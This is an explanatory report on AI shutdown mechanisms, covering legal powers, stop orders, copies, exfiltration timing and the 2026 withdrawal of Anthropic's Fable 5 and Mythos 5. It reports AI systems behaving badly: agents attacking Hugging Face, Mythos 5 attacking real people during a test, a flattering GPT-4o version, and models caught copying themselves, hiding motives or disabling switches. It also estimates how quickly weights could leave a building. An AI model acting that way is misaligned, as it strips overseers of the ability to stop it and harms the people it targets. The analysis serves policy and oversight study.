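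Cutting the network would do more in the first few hours than cutting the power. An isolated agent may keep computing while the fuel lasts, but it cannot send payments, use stolen passwords or move to another building. Colgan and colleagues warn that a single missed link could defeat the attempt, and that the legal powers to force network companies to act are unsuited to the task, untested, or both. New legislation on those powers seems more useful than new legislation on the grid.

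The study concerns dangers between a minor fault, which would give officials no reason to black out a building, and a civilisational emergency, in which they might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. It covers only American law. Within those limits its central finding is persuasive, because somebody could refute it by identifying a fast, lawful procedure that the researchers had overlooked.

### Copies, downloads and borders

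Every step on the ladder applies to a place or an account, but a model can run in many places at once, so "there's no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

The number of copies matters even if officials are good at finding them. Suppose they have a 90% chance of stopping each copy before it spreads, and that these chances are independent. With five copies in different places, they would stop all of them only 59% of the time, and with 20 copies only 12%.

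A stop order can also come too late to prevent a model from being copied. If the model's weights take up one terabyte and the building's connection carries ten gigabits a second, sending out a complete copy would take about 13 minutes. A court that ruled within a day, which would be very fast, would take about 100 times as long. Security inside the building, such as limits on how much data can leave, therefore has to prevent copying until the order arrives.

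Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. A stop order could force such a developer to shut down its own service but could not recall copies that others had downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act might not apply, since a company that gives its model away may earn less than $500 million from it. The Secretary could revise the Act's definitions each year and would have to consider how companies make their weights available. A wider definition would cover more companies but would not make downloaded copies easier to stop.

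Foreign computers pose a different problem, because the people able to stop the system may have no duty to obey an American order. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow investigations abroad where other law permits them, and an American company might have to halt a model that it runs on rented computers overseas. But if the company had lost control of that copy, the American government would have to ask the foreign data centre or the government of that country for help. A friendly country might act on the request within hours if both sides had already agreed on a procedure, but none of the American proposals described here creates one.

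### Stopping a component or a process

Even finding and stopping every copy may not end the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Stopping one component ends the process only if the other components depend on it or somebody can stop them too.

Suppose a purchasing agent orders 10,000 pumps by mistake. The supplier's agent sees the order and buys steel, the steel company books lorries, and a rival firm notices the rising price and starts stockpiling. Shutting down the first agent prevents a second mistaken order, but it does not cancel the steel or persuade the rival to stop. Nobody else in the chain has malfunctioned. To end the process, a person has to tell each participant that the original order was a mistake, and by then some of them may have their own good reasons to continue.

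The Hugging Face attack was partly like this. Later agents could use material that earlier ones had left behind, so stopping the first group would not have been enough.

Useful processes are also hard to stop. If a hospital has no way to schedule operations without an AI system, it may have the legal right to switch the system off but be unable to do so without harming patients. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who can still do the work, and practised procedures for handing it over. They also note that spare capacity can help or hinder a shutdown. A second, independent scheduling system makes a shutdown safer, but if the spare is a copy of the faulty system, responders have to find that too.

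One list gives six things that determine whether people can intervene: whether they can locate the process, observe what it does, find someone with authority to act, isolate its parts, manage without it, and fall back on something else. The list is a conceptual aid with no measurements behind it, and is useful mainly because the legal proposals concentrate on authority. The AI Kill Switch Act touches on the others by requiring companies to notify users of an order and officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but a notice sent after the shutdown leaves a hospital little time to prepare.

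### The case that local shutdown is enough

The best reply to these doubts is that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers a local cut-off technically trivial, made this point to Hall.

The record mostly supports him. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI was able to stop them once it decided to and worked out which test runs to halt. Responders got no further than the third step of the Brown ladder, and no court, network company or power company had to act. The $50,000 cloud bill and the flattering version of GPT-4o were also problems the owner could end alone.

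Vermeer describes an owner who unplugs their own machine, while the Brown researchers describe a government that has to overrule an operator or find a system whose owner has lost track of it. Both can be right, but their views lead to different priorities. If future incidents resemble past ones, governments should concentrate on making companies detect problems and act on them promptly. Legal power over networks and electricity becomes important only if a system gets beyond its owner's control, as the retrained hacking agent does in the Brown example.

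Past incidents are a poor guide to how likely that is, because they include only the systems that somebody caught, and newer agents are more capable. Still, the local case deserves priority because it has already happened several times and the remedies require few resources. It also comes first in any larger emergency, since an owner who acts at the third step makes the other three unnecessary. Vermeer doubts that owners would have enough incentive to use a switch, which is a separate question from whether it would work.

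### What only a drill could measure

All these assessments come from reading laws and working through scenarios. This method is well suited to finding gaps, such as a bill that excludes structured testing or a firm that falls below a revenue threshold. A reader can establish these facts from the text, and running an exercise would not change them. A desk study can also identify who would have to cooperate, and it takes few resources.

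Desk studies are much less informative about how long a stop order would take to carry out. Suppose officials need two hours to identify the right data centre and another hour to reach someone who can act, and that person needs ten minutes to disconnect the machines. Disconnection is technically trivial and takes up only about 5% of the 190-minute response. A desk study can list the three stages, but its figures for the first two would be guesses. The response might be faster than the law requires, because an operator who believes the warning can act without waiting for a court, or slower, if the emergency number goes to a contractor who has never heard of the procedure.

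In a fairly simple but useful drill, a company would run a harmless agent in several buildings without telling the responders which ones, and officials would try to stop every copy through the channels they would use in a real emergency. Observers would record how long each step took, whether any copy survived, whether backup generators kept machines running that everyone believed were off, and which legitimate services the officials stopped by mistake.

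California's proposed demonstrations could become drills of this kind, depending on how legislators write the rules. If a company chose the date, the model and the staff on duty, the demonstration would show only that its switch can work. An unannounced order at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would give a better estimate of the response time and would also test the state's officials.

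## Evidence on who controls the switch and whether they would use it

The people who hold a switch are part of the mechanism, and like a detector, they can fail by not acting when they should or by acting when they shouldn't. A drill can measure how quickly people carry out a stop order, but it can't show whether anyone would give the order if it cost them billions of dollars, or whether they would give it to hurt an opponent.

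### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The nearest real case began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after their release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

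The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that both models were off before midnight. Older Claude models stayed available.

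The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a much graver account by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable, and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. According to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, Anthropic denies that the government ever genuinely asked it to cooperate.

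On 26 June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

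### A fast stop without resistance

Anthropic carried out the order in less than seven hours. OpenAI took 54 days to go from the first sign of its agents' misconduct to a lasting stop, but the two periods are not directly comparable because the seven hours began after officials had already decided to act. The Anthropic case shows that the government can stop public use of a model on the same day, without involving a court or power company, if the developer obeys and controls the servers.

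The withdrawal is much weaker evidence about a system that resists, because Anthropic complied with an order it disagreed with and the models did nothing to stop the withdrawal. Semafor notes that a model might copy itself, hide its motives or disable the switch, and that researchers have already caught models trying all three.

According to Anthropic, the order also required the company only to keep certain people from using the models, not to stop running them. Blocking customers' accounts would not have stopped Mythos 5 if it had been carrying out its own plan on Anthropic's servers. In July, after the models returned, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a British government hacking test. The new classifier filters users' requests and was not designed to address this kind of behavior.

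Even a fast order cannot help until someone knows who should receive it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, the Commerce Department had just shown that it could act quickly against an AI company. But OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

### What it costs a company to stop

Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch". A shutdown interrupts the company's business and gives customers a reason to move to a competitor. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Fable 5 was off, although Anthropic had found in tests that GPT-5.5 could do what the Amazon report described.

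Suppose a company receives an alarm that has a 1% chance of being real. Stopping its main model for a day would cost $20 million. If the alarm is real, continuing would cause $5 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $500 million and other people would bear the rest. The expected damage from continuing is $50 million, so stopping is better for society. But the company's own expected loss is only $5 million, so it saves money by continuing.

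Making the company pay for all the damage would change its choice, if it had the money and expected to be held liable. A better detector could have the same effect. If 5% of alarms were real, the company's expected loss would rise to $25 million, more than the cost of stopping.

For a leading developer, the sums may be far larger. Kahn reports that a recent funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that the company had confidentially filed to go public. A 1% fall in that valuation would be nearly $10 billion. At $20 million a day, the AI Kill Switch Act's largest fine for defying an emergency order would take about 16 months to reach that amount. Nobody knows whether a voluntary shutdown would reduce a company's value by 1%, but a board preparing a share sale would worry about that possibility.

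Companies do stop AI systems when doing so does little harm to their business. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within about a day, but it had that version ready and kept its customers. Anthropic cut off internet access for its internal evaluations without interrupting any customer's work. A harder test would be whether a company halts its best-selling product over an uncertain alarm, before the public notices a problem.

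A rule that binds every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage, which may be why some company leaders want one. Hall reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark floated mandatory kill switches in September 2026. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* that Anthropic has lobbied for a shutdown power that would apply only if a model were poised to kill more than 50 people, and that would give AI companies significant discretion. The federal bill sets a lower threshold of ten deaths but requires the deaths to have happened, so neither standard is stricter in every case.

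### Businesses that depend on the model

A shutdown also affects customers, who may oppose it even when the developer is willing. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It has also announced that Tata Consultancy Services will provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and that DXC Technology will build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. These figures give a sense of how many people a withdrawal could affect, but not how much of their work would stop. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for one.

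The June withdrawal was a mild test of this dependence. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses could have rebuilt their work around it, and they could return to an older Claude model. Even so, CEPA argues that the order hurt security staff who used the models to find and repair flaws. A bank that had relied on one model for a year and dismissed the people who used to do the work would lose much more.

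As customers depend more on an AI system, its switch can become harder to use every year, even if the switch itself doesn't change. This would be less of a problem if customers could move their work to a different model within an hour. They would need to practise the move, and the second model would have to be free of the fault that caused the shutdown.

### Who decides, on what proof and with what scope

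Officials don't lose revenue when they stop a model, and public opinion may push them to act early. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Officials might also get more blame for hesitating before a disaster than for ordering a needless shutdown.

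Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified. The June order illustrates all three problems.

The Commerce Department made the decision, but its authority to do so is open to dispute. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. An essay in Harvard Law Review questions whether letting people use a model counts as releasing controlled technology, since users never receive the weights. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which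 suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The standard of proof was also unclear. The letter did not give details of the security concern, and the evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government can now switch off an American AI company whenever a vulnerability surfaces, regardless of who makes the claim. Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new models, because no developer can yet prevent every bypass. That objection is strong even if the Amazon report was alarming, because officials can choose which company to stop if every model exceeds a limit.

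An order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic's account system could not identify who was foreign. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. An official needs to know how precisely a switch can be targeted before deciding whether the evidence justifies using it.

### Rivals and lawful speech

Some observers suspected the government was punishing Anthropic. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary celebrated the June order.

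There is also evidence against this explanation. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, and CEPA reports that OpenAI limited the release of its own most advanced model because of similar White House concerns. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. The government's motive remains unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recommended that Commerce publish what the threat was and how to remove it, which would have let outsiders judge whether the government was treating companies equally.

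A shutdown power could also restrict lawful speech, because people use AI models to write articles, speeches and complaints about officials. An official might call a scandal a security matter and order a developer to stop its chatbot from discussing it. The June order concerned hacking rather than speech, but it stopped every lawful use of the models along with the suspected one. Rozenshtein explains that export law might cover some individual outputs as "technology", which would bring the government closer to deciding what a model may write.

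Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act answer these objections with graduated measures, notice to users and court review. Ted Lieu said the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (quoted in Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The bill would have been an improvement in June, because a user's trick for getting help with code probably would not have met any of its four triggers. But unless Congress also narrowed the export-control power, an official who could not meet the bill's requirements could send another letter instead.

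Graduated measures reduce the damage from an honest mistake, but they can also make deliberate misuse easier. Millions of people would notice if a chatbot disappeared, but far fewer would notice if it became slower or stopped answering one kind of question. Court review can expose this misuse, but usually only after the order has taken effect.

Congress could also require several officials to agree. Suppose each official would approve 90% of justified stops and 10% of unjustified ones, and that they decide independently:

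| Officials who must agree | Justified stops approved | Unjustified stops approved |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 90% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring two votes out of three looks much better than relying on one official, but only if the three officials are independent. If the president can dismiss all three and they vote as the president wishes, they offer no more protection than one official, which is a political form of common-cause failure. An article in Lawfare argues that the decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of federal agencies, rules out an independent federal regulator and so strengthens the case for oversight by third parties. A judge or an outside assessor could hold one of the votes, though this would slow the response somewhat.

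### The dispute over switches in chips

In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips. American AI experts, the regulator said, had revealed that the company's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", according to a statement quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes an American lawmaker's earlier plan to make chips verify their location and to restrict whether they start up, so that smugglers could not supply them to China. The plan is not evidence that Nvidia had already built such features.

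Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors and never should. It published the statement in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure for hackers to attack, in processors that hospitals, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems also use. The post compares building in a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

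The main precedent Nvidia cites is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the American government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for officials to read messages. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the chip, and the backdoor damaged users' trust. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* cites the same precedent against the federal bill.

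Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips they distrust, but its concern about a single point of failure is sound. If chips needed licences to run, someone who stole the signing keys could keep prohibited computers running, and someone who blocked the licences could stop lawful ones.

The objection to secrecy applies less to the governable chips that CNAS proposed, because buyers would know about the licence. But disclosure would still leave open who should hold the keys, and the Clipper Chip lost users' trust even though they knew about its backdoor. Buyers can't easily check billions of transistors for a hidden switch, so a single proven case would make every later denial from the same country less believable.

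Supporters of governable chips can answer that other switches cover too few systems. An order to Anthropic has no effect on a downloaded model running on a smuggled chip, but a chip that needs a licence to run would stop without one, even if its owner refused to cooperate. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, and CEPA expects Chinese systems with fewer safeguards to match Fable 5 within months. If they are right, power over American models will cover a shrinking share of dangerous models. Control over chips might last longer if buyers can't get equally good chips elsewhere.

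Each use of a switch gives foreign buyers a reason to look for one. CEPA advised allied governments after June that building on American AI leaves them dependent on a country that can withdraw it unilaterally. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that members of Britain's House of Lords called in September for a kill switch on powerful AI systems used in the United Kingdom. Such a switch would let Britain stop an American model but not keep one running after Washington had withdrawn it. Chips that accepted a licence from either government would solve that problem, but neither government could then stop a system the other wanted to run.

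### Control over systems and control over people

In June the government's concern was what people might do with Fable 5, and the order distinguished users by nationality. Nobody alleged that the model had pursued a goal of its own. The government nevertheless achieved the same result as it would have by ordering Anthropic to withdraw a model that had broken a limit. Most actuators can serve both purposes:

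| Action | Use against an AI system | Use against people |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a cloud account | Stop an agent that has exceeded its budget | Put a critic's company out of business |
| Withdraw a model | Stop a model that hides its actions | Deny a service to foreigners |
| Disable one capability | Prevent an agent from making payments | Prevent users from writing about a subject |
| Withhold chip licences | Halt a dangerous training run | Shut down another country's data centres |

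Detectors have the same double use, because a monitor that reads an agent's instructions also reads what its user asked for. Anthropic required a 30-day retention period for Fable 5 customers' data so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it later agreed to report malicious activity to the government. According to Giella, Bill Gates told NBC News that lawmakers should focus on mandatory monitoring instead of shutdown. This would give officials less power to cut people off but could give them more information about what people do.

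Some limits make the two kinds of control easier to separate. A $500 spending cap on every purchasing agent applies regardless of who owns the agent or what the owner believes. For emergency orders, Congress could require officials to state what the AI system did to justify the stop, and make the order expire after a week unless a judge renewed it. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend the June order by 19 June, 12 days before Fable 5 came back. However, a dangerous system could restart if the court were slow. Keeping the order in force until a judge ruled would prevent that, but a slow court would then prolong a mistaken or abusive shutdown.
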